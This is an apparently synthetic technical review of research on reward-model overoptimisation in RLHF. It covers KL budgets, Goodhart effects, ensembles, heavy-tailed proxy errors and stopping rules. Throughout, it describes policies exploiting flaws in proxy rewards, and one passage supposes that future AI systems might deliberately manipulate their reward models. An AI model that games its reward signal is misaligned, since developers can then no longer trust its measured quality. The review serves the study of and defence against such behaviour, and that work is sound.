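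Best-of-n and reinforcement learning need very different amounts of KL for the same gain, but they look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needs a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it then peaks at a higher gold score. A drawback of using the proxy score to measure training length is that the team could not find a formula that predicted it well.

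### The KL penalty as a form of early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran one experiment with a KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. They trained policies with several penalty strengths and plotted the gold score against KL. The curves coincided, so a stronger penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier. In the earlier example, an unpenalised run stopped at 46 nats would score as well as a penalised run that settles there.

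At the same distance, penalised policies had higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones. A team comparing the two kinds of run by proxy score would therefore choose the penalised policy, even though its quality was no better.

A reader raised this in a forum thread started by the paper's first author, Leo Gao (username leogao). The reader pointed out that the two kinds of run must produce different policies that the gold model happens to rate equally, and argued that the equivalence should not hold for a very accurate proxy, since a higher proxy score would then mean higher quality. The only explanation in the reply was a guess that penalised runs may exploit the reward model further during the many extra steps they take to reach a given KL.

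Another reader asked whether a policy stopped early and one trained with a penalty were close to each other when both were the same distance from the initial policy. The team had no data on this. They had seen only that the gold-score curves overlapped, which means early stopping alone could reach any point on them.

The researchers were less sure of this result than of their others. They said in the thread that they had seen the same behaviour in other environments, but not with some other training settings. PPO's own limit on each update also slows the drift from the initial policy, and it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty. The researchers did not know why. A team with different PPO settings should therefore check the equivalence before relying on it.

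There is also a case for the KL penalty. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note that a policy that reaches a given KL partway through a run may not be the best one at that KL, because longer training could find another with the same KL and a higher reward. They therefore trained a separate policy for each penalty strength, roughly to convergence, and used these policies to trace their curves. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, longer training under a penalty did find policies with a higher proxy reward, but they were no better by the gold standard. With a more accurate reward model, the higher reward might reflect a real improvement.

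### Why quality falls: two kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues used a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that divides such failures into four kinds, and linked two of these kinds to the coefficients.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of random error in the proxy, which makes quality rise by less than the proxy score. The paper interprets the difference between the slope of the proxy score and α as the size of this effect. If the proxy score rises by 1.0 per unit of distance in best-of-n and α is 0.7, then 30% of the apparent gain is error from the start, and stopping earlier does not reduce that share.

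*Extremal* Goodhart is the proxy's failure on answers unlike its training data. The authors think this accounts for most of β, and therefore for the peak. If so, early stopping limits the extremal effect, and β falls as reward models get larger because larger models judge unfamiliar answers better.

The remaining kinds are harder to see in the curves. In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. The OpenAI researchers expect this to look like regressional Goodhart. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this.

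A commenter in the forum thread doubted that the effects separate so neatly. The authors replied that at least some of the regressional effect does separate, and agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry". The reinforcement-learning formula partly supports the commenter's doubt, because its α depends partly on the unit of distance. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats changes α in the example from 0.35 to 0.31 and β from 0.12 to 0.10. Rescaling alone would bring α to 0.29, and the other 0.02 comes from β. The predicted peak is the same in either unit, so the choice of unit affects only the interpretation.

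### Fresh reward models in every round

If β reflects unfamiliar answers, then new comparisons on the current policy's answers should help. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model. They assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round and that distances add up. A round that covers a distance d/k gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so k rounds together gain

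R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Setting the slope to zero moves the peak to

d* = k · exp(α/β − 1), with height R* = βd*.

With k rounds, the peak gold score and the distance at which it occurs are both k times their single-round values. KL is the square of the distance, so it grows with k². In the earlier example, four rounds would reach a gold score of 3.3 at about 740 nats, compared with 0.82 at 46 nats for a single round. The best plan would be to stop each round 46 nats from where it began. Under this formula, the gain from each round would never shrink. That can't be true indefinitely, and the authors expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

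In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small open models. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the proxy reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm was the gold standard. In each round, they added comparisons for 1,000 instructions, then trained a policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak penalty.

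The most reliable method was to pool the comparisons from all rounds and restart from the initial policy each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero when KL exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive at high KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. But the improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

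Part of the improvement probably came from having more data. The first reward model was trained on about 1,000 comparisons and the last on about 4,000, and Gao and colleagues saw little learning below 2,000. Newer data seems to have helped too, because policies did better than in the first round even when each reward model was trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons.

Restarting does not match the formula, which assumes that each round continues from the last. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy instead, the results were much worse. The policy over-optimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers had become less varied, so later training had few different answers to learn from. Starting each round from a point between the previous starting point and the trained policy gave steady improvement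 on average, but the most over-optimised runs did not recover.

Every round ran for the same 6,000 steps instead of stopping at its peak, so this is not a fair test of the best plan under the formula. It does suggest that the assumption of constant coefficients is wrong, since the reward models improved from round to round while the gains shrank. It also shows that the harm from training past the peak depends on whether the next round starts afresh or continues from the same policy. A team that restarts discards the damaged policy and keeps the comparisons, while one that continues carries the damage forward and so has more reason to stop each round early.

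### Do several reward models remove the peak?

Coste and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiments with open models, including a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and the same AlpacaFarm gold model. They found the same rise and fall, which makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to OpenAI's models. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement between people. Like Dubois and colleagues, they found over-optimisation under best-of-n hard to see without this noise.

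They then trained *ensembles* of five reward models on the same data, with different random seeds. The simplest way to combine the five scores is to average them, but one badly mistaken model can still pull the average up. The team therefore also tried two cautious rules. One uses the lowest of the five scores. The other takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

score = mean − λ · variance.

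Suppose four models score an answer 0 and the fifth scores it 5. The average is 1, the lowest score is 0, and the rule with λ = 0.5 gives 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. Under either the lowest score or the rule, the policy gains nothing from fooling only the fifth model.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers (a KL divergence of 8.4 nats), gold scores did not decline under either cautious rule, but they did under plain averaging when the labels were noisy. All three rules ended with higher gold scores than single reward models, by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it.

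PPO moved the policy much further, and without a KL penalty the gold score still fell under both cautious rules, though by less than with a single reward model. With either rule, a small penalty of 0.01 prevented the decline without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing the decline took a penalty of 0.2, which left the policy clearly worse than it could have been. One would expect this if a penalty acts like early stopping, because a strong enough penalty holds the policy short of its peak.

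Ensembles alone reduce the decline under PPO but do not remove the peak. With the small penalty and noisy labels, Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000, and the gold score stayed close to its best. They concluded that ensembles remove the need for early stopping, but the run shows only that this combination was stable for 10,000 steps. A penalty can make the KL level off, so the extra 7,000 steps may have added little KL distance, and they do not show that the ensemble would be safe at any distance.

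The gold score can miss flaws that are visible in the sample answers. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained against a single reward model wrote a long paragraph that repeatedly called the airport "a major hub". Policies trained with the two cautious rules repeated themselves less, but one said the same airport was about 43 miles away and the other said about 70.

An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members share. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with reward models trained mostly on real human preferences. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed on the answers of optimised policies, especially if the reward models came from different pretraining runs. Ensembles that mixed pretraining runs therefore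 worked better than ensembles from a single run, the kind Coste and colleagues used.

Even in the mixed ensembles, the members shared faults that policies learned to exploit. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too wordy when it was for general quality, and an assistant overused formulaic layouts. The members agreed about these answers, so penalising disagreement would not have helped.

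Another limitation is that five reward models take more memory and computing time than one. Coste and colleagues compared each ensemble with single models the size of its members, not with one larger model. In the forum thread, one of the 2022 authors guessed that ten reward models with 10 million parameters each, simply trained on shuffled data, would do "a lot worse" than a single one with 100 million. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), later researchers have reduced the overhead by attaching several scoring heads to a shared network, or by averaging the weights of several reward models into one.

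### The limits the authors set

In the forum thread, the 2022 authors listed three gaps between a policy's reward and what people want: the reward model does not fit its data perfectly, it is less reliable on unfamiliar answers, and the data may not reflect what people intend. For example, labellers may prefer an answer that only appears to do what they asked. The simulation leaves out this last gap because the gold model is not a person, and the authors thought the gap could be most of the difficulty.

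Gao and colleagues also warned that the simulation may not carry over to real feedback, because reward models resemble one another. All of theirs, including the gold model, used the GPT-3 architecture. If the gold model shares some of the proxy's mistakes, it will overrate answers that exploit them, and the measured peak will come later than the one careful human judges would find. It is therefore safer to use the paper's distances to judge how the peak moves than to set limits for a real run. Almost all of the evidence comes from InstructGPT prompts, mostly with default PPO settings, though Gao and colleagues mention visually similar curves on WebGPT, an OpenAI project that trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web.

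The researchers thought it plausible that stronger AI systems would one day be able to manipulate a reward model deliberately, perhaps with an abrupt change in behaviour, and that the paper's formulas might then break down. If a team fitted α and β to checkpoints from before such a change, the predicted curve would not show it.

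## A 2026 law that sets the budget from the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues could not find a formula linking the peak to the amount of preference data. Four years later, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. In their formula, the limit on how far a policy should move from the initial policy, measured in nats, grows with the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons its reward model has learned from.

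### The model and its bound

The theory assumes a large pool of possible answers, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer admissible with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs of answers, which the team picks without knowing the rewards or the prompt that will come up.

The initial policy chooses among the admissible answers without any information about their rewards, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy can use all the comparisons, but its average KL divergence from the initial policy may not exceed a budget K. Its average gain in gold reward is then at most

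gain ≤ σ√( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The proof has two halves. One limits the gain by distance. For any positive number t, a standard inequality gives

t · gain ≤ K + log E₀[ exp( t(R − μ) ) ],

where R is the gold reward of the chosen answer and E₀ is an average over the initial policy's choices. With normal rewards the last term is at most t²σ²/2, so the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A policy that moves 8 nats can therefore gain at most 4σ.

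The other half limits the gain by the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which at most 2pM are admissible on average. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is still μ. At best, the policy picks the highest-reward answer among the admissible answers that annotators compared. On average, the largest of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and a similar calculation here gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

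Neither half depends on how the team trained the reward model. The bound therefore holds for any proxy, with clean labels or noisy ones.

### What the bound prescribes

Once K reaches log(1 + 2pM), a larger budget no longer raises the ceiling, because the data has become the limit. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a budget that grows like log(pM). With p = 1, the numbers are:

| Comparisons M | Budget from the bound, log(1 + 2M) | Ceiling on the gain | Budget in the matching construction, log √(2M) |
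|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 nats | 3.8σ | 3.5 nats |
| 10,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.5σ | 5.0 nats |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | 5.2σ | 6.7 nats |

Collecting 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 37%.

The last column comes from a design showing that a policy can get close to the bound. The design takes √(2M) answers and compares every pair. 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 answers completely, and the policy picks the best admissible one. The upper bound allows for a policy that knows the best of as many as 600,000 answers, which 300,000 comparisons could not really identify. The useful budget in this design is log(p√(2M)), about half the budget from the bound, so the theory fixes the budget only to within a factor of about two.

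The budget is also uncertain because the paper gives no way to measure p, which stands for how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others. Lowering p from 1 to 0.001 would cut the bound's budget for 300,000 comparisons from 13.3 nats to 6.4. Results from AlpacaFarm suggest that p = 1 is too high. Its reward model was trained on 10,000 human comparisons, for which the table gives a budget of 5.0 to 9.9 nats, but human judges saw no improvement between best-of-16 (1.8 nats) and best-of-1,024 (5.9 nats).

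The rule is more useful for estimating how the budget changes with the amount of data, because p cancels out when pM is large. Each doubling of the data adds 0.7 nats to the budget under the bound and 0.35 under the construction. A team that measured a peak at 5 nats with 10,000 comparisons could expect the peak at roughly 6 to 7 nats with 80,000.

The theory also has no peak, because the ceiling is flat beyond the budget. In the construction, the proxy score of an answer is the best possible estimate of its gold reward given the comparisons, so the average gold reward always equals the average proxy score. Exceeding the budget would waste effort but not lower the gold reward. Real reward models are worse estimators, and the theory does not predict how quickly quality falls when a policy over-optimises one.

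### The test with a 70-billion-parameter judge

Aouad and colleagues then tested the formula with a simulated judge, as Gao and colleagues had. The gold standard was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, an open reward model, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, the researchers sampled 600 answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and split them into 300 pairs, giving 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on sets ranging from 600 comparisons to all 300,000.

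To evaluate each proxy, they sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n for n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They also tried *exponential tilting*, which reweights the sampled answers by proxy score to approximate the policy that a long run with a KL penalty would reach. In some experiments they drew the labels at random, with probabilities that depended on the gap in gold reward, which changed about a third of them.

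The team fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to the peak gold rewards. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | clean | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | clean | tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
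| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | noisy | tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | clean | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish √log M from log M much less well. The two fit about equally well for the smallest proxy, and log M fits slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, the team's significance tests favoured √log M. The curves are hard to tell apart because √log M plotted against log M is almost a straight line over this range, deviating by only about 4% of its total rise. The difference matters more for extrapolation. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million would add 59% of the gain seen between 600 and 300,000 if √log M is right, and 74% if log M is right.

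All these fits concern the height of the peak, but a team choosing a training length needs its location, which the experiment tests much less. The appendix plots best-of-n curves for four dataset sizes, but the paper does not fit the peak's location as a function of M. The sweep would also have missed many of the predicted locations, because it ends at about 8 nats and, with p = 1, the bound's budget exceeds 8 nats once there are more than around 1,500 comparisons.

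In the experiment, the number of prompts and weight updates grew with the amount of data. The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covers only two prompts. Each reward model made one pass over its data in batches of 600 comparisons, which meant one weight update for the smallest dataset and 500 for the largest. Some of the improvement may come from the extra prompts or updates, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might produce a different curve.

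Finally, the theory does not really describe this experiment. In the theory, any answer that nobody has compared is expected to earn a reward of μ, so a policy choosing only among new answers would gain nothing. All the test answers were new, yet the proxies still did better than average because they had learned features that good answers share. The close fit therefore supports the formula as a description of reward models much more strongly than it supports the explanation behind it.

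### When errors have heavy tails

The appendix uses four prompts to check the assumption that gold rewards are normally distributed. The scores are skewed towards low values for all four, most strongly for a creative-writing prompt. The formula still fitted well, so it seems to tolerate moderate departures from normality.

Extreme departures are more serious. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the proxy score into true quality and an error. They considered *heavy-tailed* errors, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. They proved that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score under any KL limit above zero.

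Suppose that the chance of an answer being overrated by more than t points is 1/t³. One answer in a billion is then overrated by more than 1,000 points. A policy that gives such answers 0.2% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least about 2 points with a KL divergence of only 0.03 nats from the original policy. If it uses answers overrated by 100,000 points, the same rise requires 0.0005 nats. If errors are instead normally distributed, using rarer answers requires a larger divergence. With a standard deviation of one point, a 2-point rise requires about 10 nats using answers overrated by 10 points and 20 nats using answers overrated by 20.

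The policy in this example has barely changed, so neither has its true quality. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic* because the optimisation has achieved nothing. It is consistent with the bound of Aouad and colleagues, which only limits the gain for any proxy, so a policy can stay well within the budget and still gain nothing. Heavy tails in the gold rewards would be a different problem, because they would break the bound itself. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), the √K limit requires rewards with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and somewhat heavier tails add a term proportional to K.

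Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They also searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. If a policy produced the best of these sequences in 1% of its outputs, it would move about 13 nats and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out rarer and larger errors.

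A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post presenting the theory, objected that training would have to sample some of the extreme answers to learn such a policy, and that their scores would be easy to spot as outliers. The post had claimed that it could be "impossible" to tell such a policy from the initial one by its behaviour, and the author changed "impossible" to "difficult". The author was still worried about future training methods that optimise better and are harder to inspect. The danger in current runs is also doubtful because PPO can reinforce only what the policy has drawn, and a run of 256,000 episodes, like InstructGPT's, would almost certainly never draw a one-in-a-billion answer. The risk is greater if a series of smaller errors leads the policy towards the extreme ones.

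If real reward models have light-tailed errors, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and *independent* of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. They suspect that real errors are not independent of quality, because answers with large errors tend to be bad. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

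Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examined what happens without independence. If quality and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the average quality of answers with a proxy score above a high threshold m is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

When quality varies more than the error does, this keeps rising with m whatever the covariance. It never rises and then falls, so even correlated normal errors cannot produce the peak. In their heavy-tailed example, where bad answers tend to have the largest errors, quality falls to its lowest possible value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had likewise found, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that the error's tail determines whether optimising too far is useless or harmful.

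A different measure of distance could close the loophole. KL divergence averages the *logarithm* of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, so a huge increase in the probability of a very rare answer adds little. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergence, which gives large ratios more weight. In its order-2 form, it is the logarithm of the average ratio. The two policies in the earlier example have KL divergences of 0.03 and 0.0005 nats but order-2 Rényi divergences of 8.3 and 12.9, so a Rényi limit of 5 would exclude both. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit keeps the reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. In their experiments, it also kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL limit did. The forum post suggests a simpler safeguard, which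 is to cap how many times more likely any action may become.

### From nats to steps

Aouad and colleagues trained no policy, and a budget calculated from their formula may be too small for reinforcement learning. The bound concerns the least movement that could produce a given gain. Best-of-n comes fairly close to that minimum, but PPO moves much further for the same gain. Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward model on about 64,500 comparisons, for which the bound gives 11.8 nats even with p = 1, yet their policy was still beating the reference summaries at 18 nats. A team using PPO would have to measure the peak once and could then try the logarithmic rule to adjust the budget when the amount of data changes, although nobody has tested the rule on trained policies.

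Even a correct budget in nats does not determine a number of steps. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that the speed of training depends on *reward variance*, which is how widely the reward model's scores vary across the policy's own answers to a prompt. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give them nearly equal scores. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO then have almost nothing to push on. Razin and colleagues proved that, for an idealised version of such training, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

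(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. The actual time may rise by more.

They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, using ArmoRM, a strong open reward model, as the gold standard. Five proxy reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. A sixth was the gold model with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the prompts, so it still ranked the answers to each prompt exactly as the gold model did. They put all the reward models on a common scale and trained policies for six passes over the prompts.

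The sixth reward model had a variance of 0.11, and the policy learned much more slowly from it than from less accurate ones. The proxy trained only on the policy's own answers had a variance of 0.63, although it ranked just 66% of pairs of such answers correctly. Across these six reward models, variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in training reward after one pass and at 0.83 with the rise in gold reward. For the first couple of passes, training on a proxy could even improve the policy faster than training on the gold reward. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

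High variance therefore makes the peak come earlier, as well as speeding up early improvement. A team that replaces its reward model but keeps the old number of steps may stop well short of the new peak or run past it. The same can happen if the team keeps the reward model but changes the policy, because a reward model that clearly separates one policy's answers may give another's nearly equal scores. Accuracy matters too, since Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a lower KL.

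A team can record the KL divergence during the run and stop when it reaches the budget, whatever the step count. The team can also predict the training length from the first few checkpoints. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run that has reached 0.5 nats after 100 steps should reach 8 nats after about 400. The team would need to repeat that estimate for every new reward model, initial policy or learning rate.

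## A stopping rule with a proof, tested in small decision problems

A budget derived from the amount of preference data doesn't depend on how good the reward model turns out to be. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead based their stopping rule on how closely the proxy agrees with the true reward. They proved that a developer who knows an upper limit on the disagreement can stop training before the true reward starts to fall, without measuring the true reward. They tested the rule on small artificial problems, not on language models.

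### Policies as points in a shape

The problems are *Markov decision processes*. At each step, an agent in one of several states chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to another state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ makes a reward t steps ahead count γ^t times as much as an immediate one.

A simple example is a help-desk assistant with two states, a hard question and an easy one, and two actions, a long answer and a short one. The next question is equally likely to be hard or easy, whatever the assistant does. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Two probabilities describe any policy, h for giving a long answer to a hard question and e for giving a long answer to an easy one.

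A policy's *occupancy measure* lists how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less:

η(s, a) = Σ γ^t · P(state s and action a at step t)

The weights γ^t add up to 10, so each state gets 5. The four entries are 5h and 5(1 − h) for long and short answers to hard questions, and 5e and 5(1 − e) for easy ones. The policy's expected total reward, or *return*, is the sum of the four entries, each multiplied by the reward for its state and action.

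Since h and e can each take any value from 0 to 1, the possible occupancy measures form a square. Its corners correspond to the four policies that never randomise. Larger problems give a *polytope*, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, because any mixture of two achievable occupancy measures is also achievable. The return is linear in the occupancy measure, so each reward function defines a direction in this shape. The return rises fastest along that direction and stays constant at right angles to it.

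### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Suppose that short answers earn nothing. A long answer to a hard question is worth 2 points, and a long answer to an easy question is worth −1, because it wastes the reader's time. The proxy is right about hard questions but gives long answers to easy ones +1. Then

true return = 5(2h − e)

proxy return = 5(2h + e).

With h on the horizontal axis of the square and e on the vertical axis, the proxy points in the direction (2, 1) and the true reward points in the direction (2, −1). The angle between them is 53°.

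Karwowski and colleagues idealise training as *steepest ascent*, which always moves in the available direction that raises the proxy return fastest. From the centre of the square, h rises twice as fast as e until h reaches 1. The policy can't give more than 100% long answers to hard questions, so the path then turns and runs straight up the side.

| Point on the path | h | e | Proxy return | True return |
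|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Path meets the side | 1 | 0.75 | 13.75 | 6.25 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 15 | 5 |

Before the turn, the assistant was already giving long answers to easy questions more and more often, but its improvement on hard questions outweighed the harm. After the turn, further training only exploits the proxy's mistake.

The same thing happens in larger problems. Inside the polytope, the path follows the proxy's direction, and the true return must rise as long as the two rewards are less than 90° apart. Each time the path meets a face, it turns to run along it, and the true return may start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues show that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one leg of the path to the next, so later legs point further away from the proxy's direction and are more likely to lower the true return. But a decline is not inevitable.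 In the example, the true return would rise all the way if long answers to easy questions were really worth +0.5.

### When to stop

The developer doesn't know the true reward's direction, only that it lies within some angle θ of the proxy's. Suppose that the next leg of the path makes an angle α with the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the opposite side of the proxy from the path, at an angle of α + θ to it. If that sum exceeds 90°, the next leg could lower the true return. The condition is equivalent to cos α < sin θ, and the developer can calculate cos α from the proxy return. The rule is therefore to stop before the first leg on which

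(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ · G.

Distance here means the straight-line distance between two occupancy measures, and G is the largest proxy gain per unit of distance in any direction.

In the example, the first leg gains 6.25 over a distance of 3.95, which gives the maximum rate of 1.58 per unit. With θ at 53°, sin θ is 0.8 and the threshold is 1.26. The second leg gains 0.71 per unit, so the developer stops where the path meets the side, which is the peak. If the developer knew the angle was at most 20°, the threshold would be 0.54 and training would continue. That would be safe, because every reward within 20° of this proxy also favours long answers to easy questions.

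Among the policies on the path, the one at the stopping point has the highest return under the least favourable true reward. It isn't necessarily a very good policy. The assistant stops with a true return of 6.25, while an assistant that gave long answers only to hard questions would earn 10. The rule can also stop training too early. If the true value of long answers to easy questions were +0.5 and the developer still assumed an angle of 53°, stopping at the side would give up a tenth of the available improvement.

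Karwowski and colleagues also describe how to resume training after the rule stops it. The developer collects better information about the true reward, corrects the proxy and continues with a smaller θ. In the example, a few human judgements of long answers to easy questions would be enough to turn the policy towards the best corner. The researchers prove that this procedure ends at the best policy if the angle shrinks to zero, but they do not test it.

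### What the rule cost in experiments

The test problems included grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, some with a cliff to avoid, as well as branching trees and random environments with up to 512 states. For each problem, the team drew a true reward and an unrelated reward at random, and blended them in different proportions to make ten proxies.

The team used two methods to vary *optimisation pressure* instead of the number of training steps. One added α times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to the reward. The other chose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the best return still achievable after that action. Here α is a setting, not the angle above. Lowering α takes the policy from nearly random to nearly optimal for the proxy. As in the 2020 sweep of KL penalties on Reddit summaries, each point on a curve is a separate solution, not a checkpoint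 from one run.

The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Proxies at a larger angle to the true reward tended to produce larger declines and earlier peaks, while the number of states made no significant difference. The 19.3% depends on the mix of problems and the random rewards, so it can't be used to estimate how often real reward models cause a decline.

With the stopping rule, the true return never declined. This was expected, because the team knew both rewards and could give the rule the exact angle, and the theorem then rules out a decline whatever the training method. If the method behaves differently from steepest ascent, the only possible harm is that the rule stops at a worse point than it could have.

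The rule gave up a good deal of true reward:

| Environment | Average loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |
| Grid with a marked path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grid with rewards at the exits | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Branching tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Random environment | 10% | 0.1% |

Where the table gives a range, the two ways of varying pressure gave different figures. Results in individual cases ranged from a total loss to a gain of 62%. Karwowski and colleagues also fitted a line to the cases in which the true return would have declined without stopping. The line suggests that stopping helped on average only if the decline would have exceeded about 21% of the range between the worst and best policies. It explains less than a quarter of the variation, but most declines were probably much smaller than 21%. In separate runs on random environments,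 the average decline was about 3% of the range or less, including cases with no decline. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule when avoiding a decline matters more than performance.

### Applying the geometry to a language model

RLHF is usually a one-step decision problem in which the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 48-token summary has about 10^225 possible versions. Each version adds a dimension to the polytope, so nobody can compute the polytope or locate its faces.

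The starting point also differs. In the theory, training starts in the interior of the polytope, and the true return must rise along the first leg of the path. A fine-tuned language model already gives almost every possible answer a probability close to zero, so it starts very close to most of the faces, and the first leg could be very short.

The angle is the hardest part to transfer. For a single prompt, cos θ is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over all possible answers, weighted equally. Almost all of those answers are gibberish, so the angle mostly measures how well the reward model scores gibberish. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements or from the amount of training data, but if the estimate is too low, the true reward can fall as much as it would with no stopping rule.

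A reader of the authors' forum post about the paper, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, made a related objection, that Goodhart's law concerns proxies that fail completely in new conditions rather than proxies that are slightly wrong everywhere. The reader gave the example of a British reward for dead snakes, which led people to farm them. The theorem covers such a proxy only if θ is large enough to allow for the snake farms, and a developer who checks the proxy only under familiar conditions would set θ too low. Another reader thought that reinforcement learning on language models was "probably extremely dissimilar" from steepest ascent in this space.

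### Replacing the angle with a correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, avoid the gibberish problem by measuring the correlation r between proxy and true rewards only on what the initial policy does. A team can estimate r by having experts rate a sample of the initial policy's answers. With 400 rated answers and a correlation of 0.4, the margin of error is about 0.08 either way.

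Laidlaw and colleagues used r to derive a lower limit on the change in true reward, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the exact worst case. If the average proxy score has risen by g, then

true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

Both gains are in standard deviations of the initial policy's scores. The χ² divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the ratio of the new policy's probability to the initial policy's, minus one. The last square root measures movement at right angles to the proxy, so the geometry is the same as before, with r in place of cos θ.

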